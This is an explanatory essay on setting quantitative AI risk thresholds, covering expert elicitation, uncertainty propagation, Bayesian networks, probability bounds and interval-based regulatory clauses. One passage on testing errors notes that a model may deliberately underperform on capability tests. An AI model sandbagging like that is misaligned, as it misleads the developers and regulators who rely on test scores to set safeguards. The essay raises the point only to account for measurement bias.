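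The mean of the humans' combined distribution lay above the 75th percentile because a small share of very high values pulled it up. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a problem for thresholds, which mostly concern models more capable than today's.

Some of the spread was probably error. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the tenfold gap alone is a good reason to follow that advice.

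Biological risk is even harder to estimate. In the methods paper, Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both biology and AI well, and they note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose, because even if a type of attack had not happened in 50 years, its yearly probability, assumed constant, could still be up to about 6% (at 95% confidence), almost 600 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. The bound is also of little use for estimating future risk if AI changes what attackers can do.

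Existing estimates for biology are therefore often conditional. Murray and colleagues cite 2025 GovAI work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical test result, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. This fills in part of a risk model, but someone still has to find out whether AI helps that much.

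### Carrying uncertainty through a model

Suppose a risk model has three factors: the probability that someone makes a serious attempt to build a weapon in a given year, the probability that AI then gets them past the technical obstacles, and the probability that the finished weapon causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that the evidence puts each factor between 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying the three low ends gives 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and multiplying the three high ends gives 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The high end of each factor is 10 times its low end, but the high end of the product is 1,000 times its low end. With five such factors, it would be 100,000 times.

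Interval multiplication allows for all three factors being at their worst together. An analyst who finds that unlikely can use Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random drawing in SaferAI's last step. It requires a distribution for each factor. If each range is the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, each factor has a 5% chance of being below 0.01, a 5% chance of being above 0.1, and a median of about 0.032.

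If the three draws are independent, the product has a median of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a mean of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ and a 90% interval from 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. (This case can be solved by hand. In powers of ten, each factor is −1.5 ± 0.5. The medians add up to −4.5, and the independent errors combine to 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87.) The top of the interval is now only 54 times the bottom. The range has shrunk without any new evidence, mainly because independent errors tend to cancel out.

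Now suppose the factors are fully dependent, so that if one is high, the others are equally high. The median stays at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the 90% interval widens to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, and the mean rises to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times what it was. A limit of 1 in 10,000 lies between the two means, even though the experts' answers about each factor are the same in both cases.

For AI, independence is usually the less believable of the two. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. An AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection, so an analyst who underestimates one ability will tend to underestimate the other. But estimating these links is a lot of work, because five factors have ten pairs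 and ten factors have 45.

SaferAI's simulation accounts for some of the links between its input values. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces runs in which every value is high. The simulation leaves out other links, such as the possibility that more attackers might try if success became more likely.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent why factors are correlated. It is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its causes.

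Suppose an attack has two steps, and there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is highly skilled. If it is, each step succeeds half the time. If it isn't, each succeeds 5% of the time. Overall, each step has a 14% chance of success, and someone who multiplies 14% by 14% will put the attack's chance at about 2%. The correct figure is

0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 5.2%,

because the same skill helps with both steps. The network can also use new evidence. If tests show that the model is highly skilled, the attack's chance of success rises to 25%. If an attack succeeds before anyone has tested the model, the probability that it is highly skilled rises from 20% to 96%.

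Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation work well together, and SaferAI uses both. The network sets out how the factors are connected, and the simulation samples values for them. The main drawback of Bayesian networks is the number of probabilities they need. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

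### Probability bounds analysis

If an analyst has no idea how the factors are related, they can use probability bounds analysis to calculate the lowest and highest results that any form of dependence would allow. Some food and environmental agencies already use this method.

The mean of the product of the three lognormal factors must lie between 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Each factor has a 1.67% chance of exceeding a value just over 0.14, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%, however the factors are related. With at least 95% probability, all three are below that value, so the upper end of the product's 90% interval is at most 2.8 × 10⁻³. By the same argument, the lower end is at least 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.

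| What the analyst assumes | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor is between 0.01 and 0.1, and nothing else | Anywhere in the range | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Lognormal factors, independent | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lognormal factors, fully dependent | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Lognormal factors, any dependence | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.8 × 10⁻³ |

The first row treats 0.01 and 0.1 as hard limits. The other rows allow each factor a 10% chance of falling outside those limits, and their ranges cover at least 90% of the probability.

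SaferAI considered methods of this general kind. In the methods paper, Murray and colleagues say that imprecise-probability methods, such as networks with sets of probabilities in their tables, represent ranges cleanly but can require heavy computation. That objection is fair for a network with dozens of variables but weaker for a short chain of factors, where the bounds take a few lines of arithmetic and show how much of a result depends on assuming independence. A company that publishes a simulated range could publish the bounds next to it with little extra work.

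None of these methods corrects for what the risk model leaves out. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term for unmodelled routes to harm, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also warn that their experts describe uncertainty about average damage rather than rare extremes, so the method probably underestimates risks in which a few disasters cause most of the harm. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on risk.

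### From a limit back to a benchmark score

With a model that turns ability into risk, an analyst can start from the limit and look for the ability at which risk reaches it. Suppose the central estimate of yearly risk is 10⁻⁶ for an AI model that scores 20 on a benchmark, and that it rises tenfold with every 20 points:

risk = 10⁻⁶ × 10^((score − 20)/20).

The estimated risk is 10⁻⁵ a year at a capability score of 40 and 10⁻⁴ a year at a score of 60. A limit of 10⁻⁴ a year therefore gives a capability threshold of 60.

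But the risk estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten. The true risk would reach the limit at a score of 40 if it were ten times higher than estimated at every score, and at 80 if it were ten times lower. If the best models gained 20 points a year, they would take two years to get from 40 to 80, and the developer would not know when in that period to add safeguards or stop.

The threshold moves less when risk rises more steeply with the score. If risk rose tenfold every 5 points, the same error would move the threshold by only 5 points either way. A benchmark is most useful for setting a threshold if its scores closely track risk, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that current benchmarks do this. They regard benchmarks as evidence that an ability exists, but as poor evidence of how likely or how harmful its use would be.

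Suppose the test score may also be off by 10 points in either direction. In the worst case, this error adds to the error in the risk estimate, and the range for the threshold grows from 40–80 to 30–90. If the two errors are independent and the 20 and 10 points are each half the width of a 90% interval, they combine to √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the range is 38–82. As with the three factors, the narrower range depends on errors cancelling out.

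Errors may not cancel, because those from testing can all run in one direction. Developers may not try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, or the model may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues expect that this problem would outweigh every other factor if they included it in their networks, because it would lower the estimates in all the risk models at once. If tests always understate ability by 10 points, a threshold meant to detect a true ability of 60 should be set at a measured score of 50.

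SaferAI's cyber results show two further difficulties. First, the risk depends on two benchmarks, so one risk limit corresponds to many pairs of scores. A model that is weak on Cybench and strong on BountyBench might carry the same risk as one with the opposite profile. Second, the calculation works only if risk keeps rising with ability. The human experts' estimates rose consistently, but the language model sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task. If risk falls like this, it could cross the limit at one score, drop back below it and cross it again at a higher score, giving the developer several possible thresholds.

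### A proposal for Bayesian-network thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose another way to connect risk and capability in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026 by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They object that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no lines, with a model counting as safe just below the line and risky just above it. They would instead use a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that the risk has become intolerable.

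Jackson and colleagues' sample threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if it changes the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. This wording is as vague as the thresholds companies use now, as they more or less admit, but they intend the network to make it measurable. For phishing, the variables include how believable the messages are, who the attackers are, how often defences detect the messages and how fast defenders adapt. Each variable has a few possible states; the final variable's might be "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". The probabilities of those final states change whenever someone enters new test results or incident reports.

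An analyst can also use the network in reverse, setting the outcome to "intolerable" to see which combinations of causes become most probable, or vary one ability at a time to see which has the most effect. Jackson and colleagues suggest using the results to set intermediate limits on individual abilities, which would serve as capability thresholds.

To set a capability threshold, somebody still has to decide how probable an "intolerable" outcome may be. Suppose the probability is 3% for a model that scores 50 on some test and 12% for one that scores 60. If a regulator accepts at most 5%, the threshold lies between those scores, but a regulator willing to accept 15% would allow both models.

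Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data, though SaferAI's simulation draws many of its values from experts' ranges instead. Bayesian networks need data too. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would count an expert's opinion as a number of past observations, using more for a more confident expert, but the number is a matter of judgement. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 10%, and the analyst counts this as 20 observations with 2 successes. If 3 of 10 real attacks then succeed, the updated rate is 5/30, or about 17%. If the analyst had counted the same opinion as 200 observations with 20 successes, the updated rate would be 23/210, or about 11%.

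SaferAI's models follow particular attacks in detail, while the Berkeley network is meant to show how attackers, defenders and AI systems affect one another. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues, who include researchers from both groups, recommend running several models and comparing the results. They suggest averaging the results as weather forecasters do, with more weight on models that have predicted well. Forecasters can check their predictions every day, but nobody can check a risk model against AI catastrophes that haven't happened, so the weights would again be a matter of judgement. Until risk models have a track record, it seems better to report each model's threshold separately. If one model puts the threshold at a score of 45 and another at 65, a regulator should see both numbers, because an average of 55 would hide the disagreement.

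## Thresholds stated as a single probability

The simplest risk threshold compares a single estimated probability with a fixed limit, such as requiring that the estimated probability of an AI system causing a catastrophe this year be below 1 in 10,000. Limits in other industries often take this form. Koessler and colleagues report that in Britain a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. They found that regulators very rarely state such thresholds in words.

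### The case for one number

A single probability is easy to state, and anyone can check whether it is below the limit. It also lets officials compare risks. An official who puts one risk at 1 in 5,000 and another of equal severity at 1 in 20,000 knows which to work on first. Single probabilities are also easier to test against outcomes than wide ranges are. If disasters that a forecaster rates at 10% happen 30% of the time, her estimates are too low, but a forecaster who always answers "between 5% and 40%" is harder to prove wrong.

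Maximising expected value requires only a single probability for each outcome. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and has a probability of 1 in 20,000. The expected loss is $25 million, so a safeguard that halves the probability is worth up to $12.5 million. The calculation does not use any measure of how confident anyone is in the 1 in 20,000 estimate.

An absolute probability also reveals slow increases in risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each of ten successive models raises the existing risk by 20%, each increase looks modest, but the risk ends up about six times as high as it began.

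*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) uses single numbers to compare companies whose thresholds have little in common. It calculates expected harm much as SaferAI does, subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. It estimates that public access to a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion a year in extra harm from cyberattacks, and compares this with a reference level of $1 billion taken from California's SB 53.

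Many of the inputs Anterola and colleagues use are illustrative guesses, and they have not yet carried the uncertainty through the calculation. Their result scales with the total cost of cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of that interval, the extra harm from public access is still about $13.6 billion, so uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime does not change the verdict, and a single number is adequate for that decision. The case for giving access only to vetted customers is less clear. The central figure for harm is below the reference level, but they warn that this result depends on the calibration, and a single number leaves out that important dependence.

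### Why a distribution reduces to its mean

Suppose an analyst believes that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but gives a 10% chance to a grimmer risk model that puts it at 1 in 1,000. By the law of total probability, she should weight each figure by the chance that it is right:

P(catastrophe) = 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109.

An analyst with any number of risk models can get a single probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probability under each model by the probability of that model, then adding the results. This sum is the mean of her distribution. If a catastrophe causes a loss of *L*, the expected loss is *L* times the mean. Two analysts with the same mean should therefore make the same choice about a single release, even if one is far less certain than the other.

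Howard made this argument in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988), with the example of nuclear plant failures. He concluded that anyone who must decide without further information should use the mean rather than the median, which some had suggested. The analyst's median is 1 in 100,000, well below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but her mean is just above that limit.

The grim model accounts for 92% of that mean. If she lowered its weight from 10% to 9%, the mean would fall to 0.0000991 and the release would pass. The mean is the right number for her decision, but it can depend almost entirely on a weight she has little evidence for.

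The reduction also needs those weights to exist. An analyst with only a credal set has no probabilities for its members, so she can't average them. Some theorists reply that she should always be able to supply the weights. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, holds that the difference between "ambiguity" and ordinary risk is a matter of perception and that the theory of choice doesn't need it. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, argues that ordinary probability models can already distinguish sure judgements from unsure ones. The whole model may be able to do this, but a threshold usually includes only one number from it.

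### Mean, median or percentile

The rule "the estimate must be below the limit" is incomplete unless it specifies which statistic to compare with the limit. The earlier risk model with three lognormal factors gives a different answer for each statistic. The limit here is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴).

| Statistic | Independent factors | Fully dependent factors |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, passes | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, passes |
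| Mean | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, passes | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, fails |
| 95th percentile | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, fails | 10⁻³, fails |

If the factors are independent, there is about a 17% chance that the true risk is above the limit. A rule that requires 80% confidence would allow the release, but one that requires 95% would block it.

The median is the weakest choice because it ignores how bad the upper half of the distribution is. It is the only statistic in the table that dependence does not change.

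The mean takes account of the whole distribution. It is also the easiest statistic to divide among several scenarios, because the expected numbers of disasters per year can be summed whether or not the scenarios are independent, while percentiles generally can't. US nuclear regulators compare mean estimates with their safety goals.

Using a high percentile usually adds caution. To pass at the 95th percentile, the developer with independent factors would have to cut the risk by more than half. But a percentile doesn't reflect how large the risks above it are. Suppose there is a 96% chance that a system is perfectly safe and a 4% chance that its yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10. The system passes because the 95th percentile is zero, even though the mean is 4 in 1,000, forty times the limit. A regulator who wants protection from bad surprises could require a system to pass on both the mean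 and a percentile.

The rule also has to define the event. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a 40% chance of rain is ambiguous unless the forecast specifies what counts as rain and when. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year could apply to each model or to everything a company runs. If it applies to each model, a company with twenty models could impose a total risk of almost 1 in 500 a year.

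Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if the law lets the companies it regulates choose how to measure risk. A company free to choose its statistic could report the median when the mean exceeds the threshold.

However, naming a statistic doesn't guarantee a good rule. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. But under the method they use, one success in any number of attempts puts that bound above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule. For a test of ten attempts, requiring a lower bound above 1% would fix this, because with the usual 95% interval one success gives a bound of about 0.3% and two give about 2.5%.

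### Ten releases instead of one

The mean is not enough when the same unknown risk applies to several decisions. Suppose a company plans ten releases, and its safeguards are equally likely to work perfectly for all ten or to leave each one with a 10% chance of disaster. The mean risk per release is 5%.

The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if the safeguards are flawed, and zero if they work, so the overall chance is about 33%. An analyst who sees only the 5% and treats the releases as independent gets 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The programme would therefore meet a 35% limit under the first calculation but exceed it under the second.

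Using the mean here overstates the chance of at least one disaster but understates the chance of several. The probability of two or more is about 13%, while the independent calculation gives 9%. The expected number of disasters is 0.5 either way. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Mosleh and Bier, 1996) states that, in general, uncertainty about a probability can matter to a decision when the expected outcome is not a linear function of that probability. This condition holds for the chance of at least one disaster, but not for the expected number of disasters, which is a linear function of the risk per release.

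Experience also changes the estimate. After one disaster, the company knows that its safeguards are flawed, and the risk of the next release rises from 5% to 10%. After ten safe releases, the risk of the eleventh falls to about 2.6%. Howard found the same effect in nuclear power, where the failure of one plant can substantially raise the probability that a similar plant will fail.

The chance to learn can even reverse a decision. The blog post *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* uses gambling machines that take a dollar and return either two dollars or nothing. Suppose a machine is equally likely to pay out 90% of the time or never. The mean chance of a payout is 45%, so a single play loses 10 cents on average. But a gambler who may play up to ten times should try it once and continue only if it pays, which earns her about $3.14 on average. A small trial release of an AI model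 can be worthwhile for the same reason, if any harm shows up quickly and is small enough to recover from.

A threshold can still be stated as a single probability. The 33% chance of a disaster at some point in the programme is itself a single probability. Setting a limit per release and then multiplying it across releases is a mistake, so a limit for a whole year or programme is safer. The analyst still needs the full distribution to calculate the probability for that period.

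### Elga's two bets

Everything so far assumes that a reasonable analyst may be unsure of her probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational one always has exact probabilities, even when her evidence is poor, because nobody can explain how a person with an interval of probabilities should act. His example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, after which it seems natural to put the probability of toothpaste coming next at something like 10% to 80%.

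He offers two bets on some claim H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with an exact probability *p* for H never refuses both, because at least one bet is attractive at every value of *p*. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average, which is positive if *p* is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars on average, which is positive if *p* is above 40%.

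With an interval from 10% to 80%, each bet is favorable at some probabilities and unfavorable at others. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best under at least one distribution, therefore lets the person refuse A and then refuse B.

Elga considers several ways the bettor could avoid this problem. She could bet as if her probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga argues that if the evidence can't determine an exact probability, it is odd for it to determine an exact price. She could let her interval narrow after each choice, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Or she could plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to stick to the plan, because B offers her the same gains and losses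 whether or not she was offered A.

The main replies reject his claim that no rule works. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices without them. One rule that handles the bets is Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. The rule rejects either bet if it is offered alone, because A's minimum expected value is −$5 and B's is −$7.50. But a person who follows the rule and looks ahead takes both, because she can see that accepting A will lead her to accept B, for a certain gain of $5, while refusing A will lead her to refuse B and gain nothing.

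Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that Γ-maximin escapes his argument, but noted that it sometimes makes people pay to avoid useful information. Chandler proved in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Γ-maximin passes a slightly weaker version of Elga's test, in which the person also knows that she will choose rationally later. E-admissibility fails even that version. Roberts (2013) argues instead in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that the problem goes away if imprecise belief is a form of vagueness.

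Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that the Γ-maximin reply works only if the person can predict her own later choice. People with imprecise beliefs often can't, because they tend to decide close cases on a whim, like someone guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets. The dispute continues, and a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorses his conclusion.

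### Does the argument apply to a public rule?

A regulator can fall into Elga's trap. Suppose officials think a model's main danger is either theft or customer misuse, and the probability that it is theft is anywhere from 10% to 80%. Customer checks cost $10 million and prevent $25 million in losses if misuse is the main danger, but nothing otherwise. Better security also costs $10 million and prevents $25 million in losses if theft is the main danger, but nothing otherwise. The two measures have the same payoffs as Elga's two bets, in millions of dollars. Officials who judge each measure separately by its lowest expected value will reject both, even though together they cost $20 million and are certain to prevent $25 million in losses.

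Exact probabilities would prevent this mistake, but so would reviewing the two measures together. The mistake is most likely when separate agencies review them, or when one agency reviews them years apart and ignores its earlier decision.

Elga's objections to the proposed solutions are weaker for a public rule than for an individual's beliefs. A regulator has good reason to stick to a published plan because companies spend money relying on it. Publishing the rule and the interval also makes the next decision easier to predict, which answers much of Mahtani's worry. An exact cut-off is also normal in a public rule. Lawmakers can tell everyone to use the midpoint or the upper end of the interval for the same reason they set an exact speed limit, without supposing that the evidence singles out that number.

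Unlike Elga's lone gambler, a public body may have members who differ in both their probabilities and their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem showing that no single set of probabilities and values can then respect every preference the members share, unless it copies one member's. Averaging the members' probabilities can also distort what they agree on. Suppose two members agree that two safeguards fail independently, but one puts the probability of each failure at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. Their average probability for each failure is 1/2, so independence would make the probability of both failing 1/4. But their average probability that both fail is 5/18, so the averaged probabilities imply that the failures are linked, which neither member believes.

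### False precision

The most common complaint about single probabilities is that stating one implies more knowledge than anyone has. The philosopher Mark Kaplan called this "the sin of false precision". Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and another has never been tossed. We might assign both a 50% probability of heads, even though the evidence for each is very different.

Defenders of exact probabilities reply that new evidence moves the two estimates by different amounts. If an analyst starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more head raises the probability of heads from 50% to about 50.5% for the tested coin, but from 50% to 67% for the untested one. This is a good reply, and a reason to publish how far each risk estimate would move after, say, one serious incident. But the analyst still needs a way to choose the starting probabilities.

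A single probability can depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumption. Suppose she knows only that a certain kind of AI disaster happens on average once every 10 to 1,000 years. If she treats every waiting time in that range as equally likely, the mean rate is about 0.5% a year. If she treats every yearly rate from 0.1% to 10% as equally likely, the mean is about 5%. Both assumptions are meant to express ignorance about where in the range the truth lies, but the second gives a mean more than ten times as high. Anterola and colleagues want a common unit for all misuse risks, but they offer no figure for biological risk because the evidence is too limited.

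Thresholds stated in words still require judgement, but they make it harder to see. In a passage about its model Claude Opus 4.7 that Anterola and colleagues cite, Anthropic wrote that, if "significant help" is read literally, "many models already" give it with new biological and chemical weapons. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks its policy is about. Anthropic may have been right, but it must have had some idea of how much help was too much, and readers can't see what it was. Another company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical tier for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. A model that raised the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 might not qualify, since the attack was possible without it.

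A very wide interval can hide a judgement in the same way. Suppose a regulator says that the probability of a $500 billion catastrophe is between 0 and 10%, then approves a release worth $50 million. If the regulator is weighing expected costs against benefits, the approval makes sense only when the probability is below 1 in 10,000, but the regulator never states that figure.

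## Thresholds stated for an interval or a credal set

An analyst who can't justify a single probability can still report the lowest and highest values that the evidence leaves open. The threshold then needs a clause for comparing that interval with the limit. Regulators could write the clause in three ways:

- An upper-end clause accepts a release only if the upper probability is at or below the limit.
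- A lower-end clause refuses a release only if the lower probability is above the limit.
- A two-ended clause accepts a release if the upper probability is at or below the limit, refuses it if the lower probability is above the limit, and prescribes what happens in between.

All three clauses give the same verdict when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit, but they differ when the interval crosses it. The earlier risk model with three factors, each between 0.01 and 0.1, put the yearly probability of a catastrophe between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. With a limit of 10⁻⁴, the upper-end clause prohibits the release because the top of the interval is ten times the limit. The lower-end clause permits it because the bottom is a hundredth of the limit. The two-ended clause leaves the decision to whatever rule covers the middle.

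### The burden of proof

The evidence and the limit are the same under all three clauses, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the upper-end clause, the developer has to show that the risk is low. It could do this by cutting the top of each factor's range from 0.1 to 0.046, because 0.046³ is just under 10⁻⁴. Under the lower-end clause, the regulator has to show that the risk is high, for example by raising the bottom of each range from 0.01 to 0.047.

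The EU's AI Act leaves a similar choice open. Gasiola and colleagues describe the upper bound as a deliberately cautious overestimate, and the lower bound as a way to avoid unnecessary regulation, with the drawback that it underestimates risk. They also point out that a developer who estimates probabilities only from observed frequencies has a reason to collect little data, since a harm it has never observed gets a probability of zero.

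A lower-end clause creates the same incentive, because a developer that runs no tests leaves the lower probability near zero and passes. An upper-end clause rewards research but blocks safe systems. If a system's true risk is 10⁻⁵, the public goes without its benefits until somebody narrows the interval, which may take years for a rare harm.

When intervals are this wide, the middle rule of the two-ended clause decides most cases. If every interval spans a factor of 1,000, the middle contains every system whose interval is centred, on a logarithmic scale, between about 3 in a million and 3 in 1,000. British nuclear regulators also have a middle zone, though they define it with two limits. For AI, the middle rule might allow release to a few vetted customers for six months while testing continues, and require withdrawal if the interval still crosses the limit at the end. Without a deadline,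 a developer could keep a system in the middle indefinitely.

The clause must also define the interval. The four ranges calculated earlier for the three-factor model all cross 10⁻⁴, so the definition makes no difference with a limit of 10⁻⁴. With a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the 90% interval for independent factors would pass a clause that tests the upper end, and the other three ranges would fail it.

### What a credal set keeps

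These clauses use only the two ends of the interval when they limit the probability of one event. A limit on added risk also requires knowing how the risk with a new AI model relates to the risk without it. Suppose the yearly risk without the model is between 1 and 10 in 10,000, and the model multiplies it by 1.2. The added risk is 0.2 times the risk without the model, so it is between 0.2 and 2 in 10,000.

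An analyst who has kept only the two intervals knows that the risk is 1 to 10 in 10,000 without the model and 1.2 to 12 in 10,000 with it. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives a change in risk of between 1.2 − 10 = −8.8 and 12 − 1 = 11 in 10,000, which implies that the model might greatly reduce the risk. Both limits are wrong because they combine a high baseline in one interval with a low baseline in the other, although there is only one baseline. Each member of the credal set uses the same baseline for both figures, so calculating the change separately for each member avoids this error.

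If the upper end of the added risk had to be no more than 3 in 10,000, the model would pass when the added risk is calculated from the credal set and fail when it is calculated by subtracting the intervals. The credal set still helps when the multiplier is uncertain. If the multiplier could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, the added risk would be 0.1 to 3 in 10,000, and the model would just pass.

A credal set can arise even when every input is exact. Suppose an attack succeeds only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the bounds for failure probabilities *p* and *q*:

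max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ probability that both fail ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

Here the probability that all the safeguards fail could be anything from 0 to 10%. With a limit of 5%, the developer would have to study whether the safeguards fail together, because measuring each one more precisely would not help.

A longer list of bounds can sometimes replace a full credal set. In the earlier urn, where a blue marble cost £90 and a yellow one £60, separate intervals for the two colours gave a worst-case expected loss of £100, although the true worst case was £60. Adding the fact that blue and yellow together have a probability of exactly 2/3 corrects the error. Every marble that isn't red costs at least £60 and a blue one costs £30 more, so the worst-case expected loss is £60 × 2/3 + £30 × 2/3 = £60.

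*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) gives the general result that a calculation of this kind, from bounds on events and combinations of events, never makes the worst case look better than it is. The calculation is exact if, for any events A and B, the lower probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to at least the sum of the lower probabilities of A and of B. Otherwise it may be too pessimistic. The safest practice is to calculate the exact quantity that the limit concerns for every distribution in the credal set, then take the lowest and highest values.

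### Clauses qualified by confidence

A threshold might instead require a developer to be 95% sure that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. A developer could meet this threshold even if its overall probability of catastrophe that year were about 5%, because the threshold doesn't limit how high the risk could be if the developer is wrong.

Suppose the developer is 1 − *x* sure that the risk is below *y*. The worst case that fits this statement puts the risk at *y* with probability 1 − *x*, and makes the harm certain with probability *x*. The overall probability of harm can then be as high as

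(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.0001, this equals 0.050095, about 500 times the risk level in the clause. Almost all of it comes from the 5% of doubt, where the clause sets no limit on the risk.

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) derived this bound for safety-critical software. The problem had come up in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the software in the station's main protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the whole plant, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim.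 Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

Under the bound, that step requires very high confidence. To treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 as true, an expert must be 99.91% sure that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, because the 0.0009 of doubt and the claimed risk of 0.0001 add up to 0.001. For an AI limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to be, for instance, 99.991% sure that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts would hardly ever claim 99.999% confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

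The worst case is extreme, and a developer may be able to rule it out. If the developer could show that its figure is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the remaining 5% would correspond to a risk of 1 in 100 instead of certainty. The overall probability would be at most 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000, which is still six times the limit. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of cap but consider it harder to defend.

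Less extreme doubts also matter. In an experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, twelve experts judged the safety function of a real design. Three doubted it and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, yet their mean estimate was 1 in 100.

The bound falls quickly as a system operates without failure. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 95% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 5%. It drops to 1.3% after one success and below 0.1% after 50, because a system that was certain to fail would have failed already. The calculation assumes that the demands are representative of real use and that testers notice every failure.

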